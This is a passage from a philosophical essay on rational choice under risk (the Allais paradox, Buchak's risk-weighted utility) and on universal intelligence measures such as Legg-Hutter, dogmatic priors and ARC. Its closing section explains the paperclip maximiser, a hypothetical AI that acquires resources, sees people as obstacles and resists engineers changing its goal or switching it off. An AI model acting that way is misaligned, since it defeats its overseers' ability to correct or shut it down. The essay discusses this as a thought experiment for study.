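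Later experiments have given mixed results. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile. It is most likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state the probability of each prize instead of describing a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries. In some designs it tends to reverse. Economists also disagree about how to test for it. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares asking people to choose between options with asking them to value each one.

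The cause of the Allais choices is also uncertain. In laboratory experiments, Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) found evidence that people dislike receiving nothing, but little or no evidence that certainty itself attracts them.

All this matters for predicting what people will do, but the philosophical dispute is about whether someone who makes both choices has reasoned badly.

### Why no utilities fit

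Since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, we can set *u*($0) = 0 and *u*($1 million) = 1, and write *x* for *u*($5 million). Someone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain million must have

$$1 > 0.89 \times 1 + 0.1x + 0.01 \times 0, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 1.1$$

If she also takes the 10% chance of $5 million in the second choice, she must have

$$0.1x > 0.11 \times 1, \quad \text{so} \quad x > 1.1$$

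No number is both below and above 1.1, so no utility function fits both choices. A strong dislike of getting nothing doesn't reconcile them if it is equally strong in both. Whatever the three utilities are, each choice depends on whether a 10% chance of $5 million instead of nothing is worth more than an 11% chance of $1 million instead of nothing.

### Risk as a third ingredient

Buchak thinks expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for playing safe. In her example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Expected utility theory can represent Bob's choice only by treating him like Alice, as if the second $50 were worth less to him than the first.

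Some theorists don't mind this, because they treat utilities as only a summary of preferences. But Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the summary goes wrong when the stakes rise. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110, no matter how rich or poor she was. If money never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, expected utility theory implies that she will also refuse a toss between losing $1,000 and winning any sum. This is because she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth only if the value she places on an extra dollar fell by at least one eleventh with every $210 she gained. At that rate, even an unlimited fortune adds only a limited amount of utility. Plenty of people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone is that cautious about large ones.

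Buchak's alternative is *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a gamble with a worse outcome *x*₁ and a better outcome *x*₂, which has probability *p*, the formula is

$$REU = u(x_1) + r(p)\,[u(x_2) - u(x_1)]$$

The agent counts the worse outcome in full, then adds the possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function *r* represents her risk attitude, the weight she gives to better and worse results. It runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never falls as *p* rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a coin toss for $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally, because *r*(½) = ¼. She values the gamble as if she had to play it twice and keep the worse result.

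For gambles with more than two outcomes, the agent starts from the worst and works upwards. She multiplies each improvement by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, repeat an example from Buchak's book in which *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

| Option | Working | Risk-weighted value | Ordinary expected utility |
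|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.1² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The risk-weighted values are higher for the certain million in the first choice and for the $5 million gamble in the second, which are the options many people choose. Someone with the same utilities who maximised ordinary expected utility would choose the $5 million gamble both times.

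The example works with any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99, not only 2, but it does depend on the shape of *r*. Raising a probability from 10% to 11% increases *r* by 0.0021, while raising it from 99% to 100% increases *r* by 0.0199, more than nine times as much. Expected utility theory counts the two increases equally.

Economists had used similar formulas since the 1980s, but Buchak wanted to separate an agent's risk attitude from her beliefs. In her view the risk function describes how an agent pursues what she wants, and is neither a belief nor a desire. A cautious agent's policy is to secure something fairly good before trying for something better. She doesn't expect things to go badly, and need not want less risk for its own sake. Under expected utility theory, everyone should use *r*(*p*) = *p*. Buchak replies that rationality doesn't require everyone to share one risk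 function, any more than it requires them to share one utility function.

If she is right, two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can rationally choose differently, so a theory of rational choice must include a kind of decision-making style. Even Lin's formula doesn't include this, because it weighs preferences by probability in the ordinary way. His agent could make both Allais choices only if its preferences changed between them.

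### Savage's correction

Leonard Savage, whose axioms rule out the common pattern, felt drawn to it himself. In 1954 he described how he had talked himself out of it by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
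| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the player takes, so Savage thought she could ignore them. The remaining tickets offer the same two options in both choices, so she should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. This is the reasoning behind the independence axiom. Savage changed his own second choice to the safer option and said he had corrected an error.

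Buchak answers that a player who cares about the gamble as a whole can't ignore the last column. If those 89 tickets pay a million, ticket 1 is her only way to leave with nothing. If they pay nothing, she will probably leave with nothing anyway. Buchak can fairly object that Savage's argument assumes what she disputes, namely that each part of a gamble has a value that doesn't depend on the other parts.

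The number of people who agree with Allais can't settle the matter either. Ahmed's review of Buchak's book, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, observes that the mismatch between Savage's theory and what people do may be irrelevant to whether the theory is right about what they *should* do. After all, most people make mistakes in probability. Mongin (2017) points out that Allais himself was arguing about rationality, and that the choices weren't known mainly as an empirical refutation until the late 1970s.

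### Putting the risk into the outcomes

Another way to save expected utility theory is to redescribe the prizes, as the collector did with her options. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than getting nothing in a lottery one expected to lose. If so, the two outcomes can have different utilities, and the choices no longer contradict the theory.

The regret may have to be severe, though. If $5 million has a utility of 2, the first gamble is worth 1.09 before we count regret. Since the player feels regret only one time in a hundred, it must reduce her utility by more than 9 units, over nine times what she gains from her first million, to bring the gamble below 1. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, the gamble is worth 1.01, and regret of just over 1 unit is enough.

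To limit such redescriptions, John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes should count as different only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Regret plausibly passes this test. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes Broome's rule but rejects it, because an agent may *irrationally* prefer one of two outcomes, and a theory that treated them as the same couldn't describe her. Regret also doesn't explain everyone's choices, since Bob might expect to feel none and still want to be sure of his $50.

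Pettigrew's redescription in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) also covers Bob. He assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that led to it, so "$5 million from the gamble" and "$5 million as a gift" can differ in value. He then adjusts each pair's utility by the agent's risk function. In the first Allais gamble, this lowers the utility of $5 million from 2 to 0.2 and raises that of $1 million from 1 to 1.09. The ordinary expected utility is now 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.9901, the same value Buchak's formula gave. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), Pettigrew claims that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory can.

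Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to care how an outcome comes about. Bernard Williams argued that a person may prefer that someone else cause a death than that she cause it herself. Similarly, Pettigrew suggests, a cautious person may value a prize less if she was lucky to get it.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's method is consistent, though she had doubted that it could be. She objects that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognisable in the agent's preferences. In the example, $5 million from the gamble gets a lower utility than $1 million from it, though a player who had taken the gamble would surely hope for the $5 million. The order even depends on where we set the zero of the original utility scale. If we subtract 1 from every original utility, which changes none of the agent's preferences, Pettigrew's method gives 0.1 to the $5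 million and 0 to the $1 million, reversing their order.

This objection is serious if utilities are supposed to show what an agent wants. It is weaker if, like Pettigrew's, they only have to reproduce her choices. If Pettigrew is right, caution is one of her values, and the rational-choice theorist can treat it as an input like any other.

Pettigrew also argues that departing from expected utility makes an agent worse at estimating what her options will be worth. Buchak illustrates this with Rhoda, whose risk function is *p*². Rhoda can bet on heads or on tails, winning 100 units or nothing, or decline to bet and get 50. She values each bet at 25 and declining at 50, whereas an expected utility maximiser values all three at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. Rhoda's estimates are therefore less accurate, with squared errors that add up to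 5,625 + 625 = 6,250, compared with 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 for the maximiser.

This would be a defect if 25 were Rhoda's forecast, but she knows that the coin is fair and that each bet pays 50 on average. Buchak says that Rhoda uses the number to rank options, and that she thinks it more important to be right about bad results than good ones. Buchak admits that we can then no longer see agents like Rhoda as trying to estimate the value of their options as accurately as possible.

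### Turning down a bonus

A stronger argument against caution concerns choices made one after another. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that preferences like Rhoda's can lead to a *dominated* plan, meaning that another available plan does better however things turn out.

In the Allais ticket example, Rhoda is about to choose between the certain million and the first gamble, with the same utilities as above. Before she chooses, someone offers her a bonus worth 0.001 units of utility if she lets him tell her whether her ticket is among the first eleven.

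- If it isn't, both options pay a million, so her choice makes no difference.
- If it is, the gamble now gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She values this at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the certain million, so she will gamble.

Either way, listening leaves her with the same prizes as the first gamble plus the bonus, a combination she values at 0.9911. Refusing to listen leaves her with the certain million, which she values at 1, so she refuses if she looks ahead. But she could have listened, collected the bonus and still taken the million, which would have left her slightly richer whatever her ticket was. She turns down free information and a bonus because she doesn't trust herself to take the million after hearing the news.

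Buchak accepts that choosing a dominated plan is irrational if a better one is available, and offers two responses. Rhoda could make the best plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson rejects this approach, called resolute choice, as an answer to money pumps. Or we could regard Rhoda now and Rhoda a minute later as separate decision-makers. Then the better plan is never available to her, because the earlier Rhoda can't make the later one's choice. Two people can each do their best, given what the other will do, and still end up with a result that is worse for both than another possible result. Most theorists would call that unfortunate, but would not call either person irrational.

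The second reply is awkward for anyone who wants to defend caution as a style, because they would be defending a pattern in one agent's choices by denying that a single agent makes them. Resolute choice suits that defense better, and Buchak leans towards it if the stages of one person's life are more closely united than separate people are.

Briggs adds that cautious agents find it harder to simplify their decisions. Someone who maximises expected utility can replace a group of possible results with their average. Rhoda can simplify only in certain ways, because the importance of a result depends on its rank among all the others. Buchak also concedes this, though she thinks the simplifications Rhoda can make are mostly the natural ones.

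### When nothing is certain

Thoma and Weisberg turn this difficulty into an objection to Buchak's account of the Allais choices. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units is worth 5/9. If we treat the two lower results as one result worth ¼, which is what a coin toss between them would be worth to Rhoda, the gamble's value drops to 4/9, though the prizes have not changed. To avoid such discrepancies, Buchak says an agent should apply the theory only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything she cares about.

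But in that much detail, even a guaranteed million has an uncertain outcome, because the winner might fall ill, lose a lawsuit or lose the money in a stock market crash. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible outcomes, centred on the prize's utility. The standard deviation was 0.2 units, which is quite narrow when a million dollars is worth 1 unit. Using the same risk function, they found that the million was worth about 0.887 and the first gamble about 0.900. The cautious agent now gambles in both choices, just as an expected utility maximiser would.

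They could recover the usual pattern by halving the spread and making the agent slightly more cautious. But she would then have to be almost certain that bad luck would never cancel out the benefit of a million dollars. They also tried letting money make life more predictable, so that richer outcomes had narrower curves, but again only very specific settings worked. They acknowledge that other risk functions or more realistic models of life might do better.

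Buchak (2017) answered Thoma and Weisberg's criticism in *Replies to Commentators*. They had already considered one defence, which lets each agent decide how far ahead to look. A person who treats the million as a final outcome can then be cautious about it. They worry that she will care about illness or interest rates in other decisions, so what is rational for her will depend on how someone describes the choice.

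Looking further ahead can also make caution disappear. Suppose Rhoda values every dollar equally and a casino charges $30 for a coin toss that pays $100 if she wins. She values the toss at $25 and refuses. If the casino offers her a hundred tosses as a package for $3,000, good and bad luck will mostly cancel out, and by her own formula the package is worth about $4,700 to her. She should buy it. If she turned down the same hundred tosses one at a time, knowing that all of them were coming, she would miss a deal she considers excellent. Her risk attitude would be the same in both cases, and her mistake would be failing to see the hundred offers as one decision.

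### Two permissible answers

Suppose the casino instead offers Rhoda and an expected utility maximiser a single choice between $40 and a free coin toss that could win $100. Both value every dollar equally and know the coin is fair. Rhoda takes the $40 and the maximiser tosses the coin. Among the drivers, Cara had different beliefs from Ann, and Ben had a different aim, but Rhoda and the maximiser have the same beliefs and the same aim. If Buchak is right, neither has chosen badly, and the descriptive claim holds even for agents with the same beliefs and utilities.

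This doesn't support the strong claim. If both risk attitudes are rationally permissible, neither makes an agent better at choosing than the other does. If Savage or Briggs is right, Rhoda's caution makes her a worse chooser, but the rational-choice account already counts bad choosing against an agent's intelligence. A defender of the strong claim would need a reason to call one permissible attitude more intelligent than another, and Buchak's theory doesn't provide one.

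Her theory creates a problem for anyone who wants to score both agents. Russell's formula for the perfect agent uses an expected score, so it favours the maximiser, whose toss is worth $50 on average. A judge who looked only at the worst possible result would favour Rhoda, who is sure of $40 while the maximiser may get nothing. A judge who accepted Buchak's view and wanted to hold each agent to its own standard would have to use each agent's own risk function, and by that measure both chose perfectly.

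## A universal measure of intelligence and the beliefs built into it

Comparing Rhoda and the maximiser on one scale requires a standard that belongs to neither of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one for every possible agent, whether a person, a dog, a fly or a computer program. After collecting experts' definitions of human intelligence, they concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this phrase into a formula that gives each agent a single number. The formula includes an assumption about what the world is like but leaves out the agent's own values.

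### The formula

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

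An agent's intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- π is the agent's policy, which says what it does after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
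- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)).

The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment and gives simple environments more weight. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Someone who answers 10 is using Occam's razor, probably without noticing.

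Following Occam's razor can end badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots her for it. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, and the weights in their measure are meant to reward such answers on average.

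IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it can only play chess. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest score. It is an expected utility maximiser with a particular prior and a particular goal. It takes the weights in the formula as its prior, updates them as it learns, and always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

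Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. So in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a way to estimate Υ.

### Whose goals count

Rewards come from the environment, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal. Legg and Hutter had a practical reason for setting goals through rewards. A tester can't explain a task to a dog, but she can give it a treat when it does the right thing, and the same method works on a machine that doesn't understand language.

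Legg and Hutter even avoided specifying how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores, then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000, the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which did better depends on how much the judge cares about the distant future. Legg and Hutter limited each environment's total reward to 1 instead of choosing a discount rate, so the timing of rewards in each environment determines how much early rewards matter.

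An agent with different aims can therefore get a low score for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. If a test rewards short average journeys, Ben will score below Ann because the side road adds an average of two minutes a day to his journey, even though it is the best choice for meeting his own deadline. Like Russell's formula, this measure departs from the rational-choice account by using the judge's standard instead of the agent's.

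Fixing the goal from outside avoids a problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that the same moves can come from a perfect maximiser or a perfect minimiser. Here only the rewards count, so it makes no difference which one the agent is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that getting the lowest possible score is exactly as hard as getting the highest, since an agent that could do either could do the other by treating each reward *r* as 1 − *r*. The most and least intelligent agents by this measure may therefore differ only in what they want.

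Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets what happens and issues rewards. In people, this system is internal, so the pain of touching a hot stove comes from the person, not the stove. But an agent with complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. Lin's preference function has the same weakness, because a pill could satisfy it too.

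They also considered an agent with no goal. They wrote that it might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but that nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. This is a mild version of the modest claim.

### Two agents and two games

The weights are harder to keep neutral than the goals. Suppose there are only two environments, each with two buttons. In the repeating game, an agent earns rewards by pressing the same button as last time. In the switching game, which is like one of Legg and Hutter's examples, it earns them by pressing the other button. Agent X tends to repeat its last action, while agent Y tends to switch. Neither learns very well.

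| Agent | Repeating game | Switching game | Score if repeating has weight ¾ and switching ¼ | Score if repeating has weight ¼ and switching ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If the repeating game has a weight of ¾, X scores ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.75 and Y scores ¾ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.8 = 0.50, so X is more intelligent. If we swap the weights, Y wins by 0.70 to 0.45. X and Y tie when the weights are equal.

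In the real measure, each game's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length depends on the computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter call this computer the *reference machine*. It must be universal, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run, but countless machines meet this condition. On one machine, "same as last time" might be a single instruction while "different from last time" takes several, and another machine could reverse this. The choice of machine then decides whether persistence or restlessness counts as more intelligent.

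Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranked higher, but they still described their measure as free of subjective criteria. The question is how much the choice of machine affects the rankings.

### What a bad prior can do

The answer from Leike and Hutter is that it can matter almost without limit. They studied *universal priors*, which give every environment some weight above zero, with a total of at most 1. Such a prior rules nothing out, so we might expect evidence to correct it eventually. (They used a slightly larger set of environments than Legg and Hutter and discounted later rewards, but scores still lie between 0 and 1.)

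Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. They proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, any universal prior, and any number ε above zero, there is another universal prior under which the policy's next action is the only best one. This holds as long as the agent has followed the policy so far and, under the original prior, can still expect a future reward of more than ε from following it.

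For the policy "do nothing" and an ε of 0.1, the proof constructs an environment that behaves just as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to what Leike and Hutter call "hell", where every reward is zero forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2, or 0.05. This environment therefore gets about 0.91 of the total weight, and the original prior gets about 0.09.

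Suppose the agent expects a future reward of 0.3 from doing nothing. Its share of belief is 0.91 in the environment with hell in it, where acting would earn zero, and 0.09 in the others, where acting would earn at most 1. It therefore expects at most 0.09 from acting, so it does nothing. It never learns that hell isn't real, because while it does nothing it sees the same things either way and its shares of belief don't change.

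Several results about intelligence scores follow, with ε again as small as we like:

| What stays the same | What someone may choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's prior | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score |
| AIXI's prior | The judge's prior | AIXI scores at most ε, though some agent scores at least 1 − ε |
| Any computable policy | The judge's prior | That policy scores within ε of the highest possible score |
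| A date after which rewards don't count | The judge's prior | All policies get the same score |

AIXI scores at most ε when the judge puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Every policy scores the same when the judge's machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so that its actions make no difference before the cut-off date.

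Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and strictly better in one, so this comparison can't replace weights as a way to rank agents. Wherever two agents first choose differently, either choice can be the one that an environment rewards forever while punishing the other forever, so each agent does better than the other in some environment. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is subjective and that AIXI, which Hutter invented, is only a relative theory of intelligence.

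### The search for a natural computer

The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can run a program written for another if it first loads a compiler to translate it. Switching machines therefore changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a compiler, which doesn't depend on the environment. Legg and Hutter say this length will be small for reasonable machines.

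A small change in complexity can still make a large difference. Changing each weight by a factor of three, which is less than two bits, is enough to reverse the order of X and Y. Short compilers also don't rule out dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's count, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 needs only about four extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. A compiler in the other direction has to describe the policy, but this description is short if the policy is "do nothing".

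The theorem is more useful for prediction. A forecaster with a universal prior makes a limited number of mistakes about any sequence that follows a computable rule, and changing the machine raises that limit only by a constant. Unlike a forecaster's predictions, an agent's actions affect the evidence it sees. Ann and Cara ended up on the same road because both kept watching the traffic. If Cara could learn about jams only by driving on the motorway, her estimate of 0.2 would keep her on the side road, and she would never see the evidence that would change her mind. The problem isn't confined to peculiar machines, because Cara's prior isn't strange.

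An agent that makes itself explore can avoid getting stuck like this. Leike and Hutter cite one called BayesExp. The average gap between its results and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero, whichever reference machine is used. But BayesExp has to try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because once trapped it can't do any better.

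The other option is to find a machine that is natural enough for everyone to accept. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols the machine may use, and expected that switching between simple machines would hardly affect the ranking of highly intelligent agents. They did not prove this, and counting states and symbols is only one way to measure simplicity. Markus Müller tried to derive the choice from the machines themselves by giving more probability to those that other machines can easily simulate, but found that the probabilities never settle into a stable pattern. Another suggestion is to accept only machines that have short compilers to and from some standard machine, but this still requires choosing the standard machine.

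Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. Their results don't show that two sensible machines would disagree about whether a person is more intelligent than a fly. But calling a machine sensible relies on a judgement about which worlds are likely or important, and the mathematics doesn't supply that judgement.

### Why learners need assumptions

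Perhaps an agent could avoid the problem by starting with no assumptions and letting the evidence speak for itself. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that such an agent could never generalise. Suppose a driver sorts mornings into four kinds and has seen three of them:

| Kind of morning | Motorway |
|---|---|
| Wet weekday | Jam |
| Dry weekday | Jam |
| Wet weekend | Clear |
| Dry weekend | Not seen yet |

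Most people would expect no jam on a dry weekend, but the driver can't conclude this if she considers every possible rule. She starts with sixteen rules, and two fit what she has seen. Under one, jams happen only on weekdays, and under the other, they always happen except on wet weekends. The two rules give different predictions for a dry weekend, the only case she still needs to predict. Adding more kinds of morning doesn't help, because for any kind she hasn't seen, exactly half the remaining rules predict a jam. To make a prediction, she has to prefer some rules to others for a reason that isn't in the data, and Mitchell called this a bias.

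The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, extend the point to methods of learning and searching. Any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. In the example, one person might always predict that the unseen morning will be like the most similar morning already seen, and another might always predict the opposite. Each is right under one of the remaining rules and wrong under the other.

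These theorems average performance over all possible problems, giving each the same weight. Most of those problems have no pattern, while our world seems to have plenty, so the theorems don't show that all methods are equally good in practice. Some critics of Legg and Hutter argued that the theorems made universal intelligence impossible, and Legg and Hutter replied that their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. That is a good reply, but it works only because they had already assumed that simple environments matter more.

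Researchers can prove that some learning methods work well without contradicting the theorems. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that these guarantees are relative to the set of rules the learner considers, and that any such set is a bad choice in some situations. Not everyone accepts a preference for simplicity as the right assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

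### Writing the assumptions down

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed that designers state any assumptions their tests can't avoid. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills, over some range of tasks. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough practice data. With unlimited data, even a program that just looks up the most similar situation it has seen could master any video game.

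Chollet therefore wants test designers to list all the knowledge a test assumes, and to assume only what people are born with. His list comes from research on infants and covers objects, the idea that some things act to achieve goals, simple geometry and small numbers. His puzzles, known as ARC, use coloured grids and avoid words, arrows and anything else a person has to learn. A machine with more built-in knowledge than this shouldn't take the test, and one with less will be at a disadvantage.

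Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He argues that human intelligence is general only in the way physical fitness is. A fit person can climb, swim and play basketball, but nobody, however fit, can live on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but they do worse at finding the *longest* route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet thinks a measure has to start from the tasks that matter to us, and he calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective".

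Chollet counts only some starting assumptions as inputs. He separates knowledge about things in the world, which a test should control for, from assumptions that govern how a person learns, such as that events have causes and that the world is continuous in space and time. He says a test shouldn't control for these assumptions because "they *are* intelligence". He admits that the boundary is partly subjective, and that our inborn sense of direction could go on either side. His account supports part of the strong claim, because it makes at least some beliefs about the world part of intelligence itself.

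*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the newest version of his test, gives the test-taker a series of games without instructions. It examines four abilities: exploration, modelling, planning and goal-setting, which it describes as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". But the designers chose each game's objective and the player has to discover it, so the test measures how well a player works out what somebody else wants done, rather than what the player values. Someone who ignored the objective and made up a better game would get a bad score.

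### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score draws on tests that psychologists give to people and covers ten abilities, such as mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

None of the ten is about motivation or having values. The only preferences included are the user's, which the system has to remember and apply. One sample question is whether people would typically get angry on learning that someone had burned children for fun, and a system can answer correctly without itself caring that the children were burned. Planning is included, but only as devising steps towards a given goal. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Self-Sustaining AI" as AI that can gather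 resources and defend its own existence, and say that it might arrive before or after AGI.

They don't explain why they left motivation out, though tests of mental ability generally leave it out too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) infers from the definition's structure that autonomous agency is excluded, but criticizes the definition for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough.

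The definition has weights, though no prior over environments. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices, and their results show how much the choice affects the score. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 points across general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. It would score about 68% if those three subjects got half the total weight, but about 32% if long-term memory storage did.

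But no weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. On a short list of tasks that people care about, one agent can be better at everything, and then the judge's weights can't change the order. Leike and Hutter's result, that when two policies differ each beats the other in some environment, needs an environment for every point where policies might differ, which rewards one choice forever and punishes the other forever. Leike and Hutter point out that such environments can be fairly simple, but a short list of useful tasks doesn't include them.

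### Suiting the test and having a style

In all three measures, the tester sets the goal, so none of them supports the strong claim about values. But Legg and Hutter's formula does make the beliefs an agent starts with part of its intelligence. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior reasons flawlessly from that prior, so its choices are perfect by its own beliefs, yet it can score near the bottom on their formula.

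A rational-choice theorist can reply that the formula measures success, which depends partly on luck. A hiker who happens to start with an accurate map will get home sooner than one who doesn't, but isn't more intelligent as a result. This reply seems right about knowledge of particular facts, which Chollet also wants to control for. It is less convincing about the assumptions a learner needs to use evidence at all. Someone who gave no weight to the idea that similar causes have similar effects could watch traffic for a lifetime and learn nothing, and it would be odd to call her highly intelligent but unlucky.

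Lin's proposal also depends on the claim that a coherent and individual style is itself a merit, which the results about priors don't support. Every agent that learns has some bias, so having one can't distinguish more intelligent agents from less intelligent ones. When a prior raises an agent's score, it does so by suiting the environments that carry the most weight, however many other agents share that prior. For example, when the repeating game has a weight of ¾, Y could raise its score from 0.50 to 0.75 by copying X in everything. The two would then be indistinguishable, but X would still score 0.75.

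## The paperclip maximiser and whether goals count towards intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's measure the tester chooses the goals, so an agent that plans very well towards some other goal can get a low score. The best-known example is an imaginary machine that predicts events and makes plans far better than any person. Its only final goal (the only thing it pursues for its own sake) is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits the example to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

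People would eventually be obstacles to the machine, even though it doesn't hate them, because they use materials it could turn into paperclips and might try to switch it off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. A modest goal isn't necessarily safer. A machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could make them in a minute and then count them repeatedly, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. If no other action serves its goal better, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks.

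The machine would also protect its goal. Suppose it expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps this goal, and a thousand if its engineers replace the goal with human welfare. It judges both futures by its current goal, so it tries to stop the engineers.

People can easily feel torn about whether the paperclip maximiser is intelligent, because nobody could outwit it, but it uses its abilities to make paperclips.

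### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom thinks the combination is possible. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

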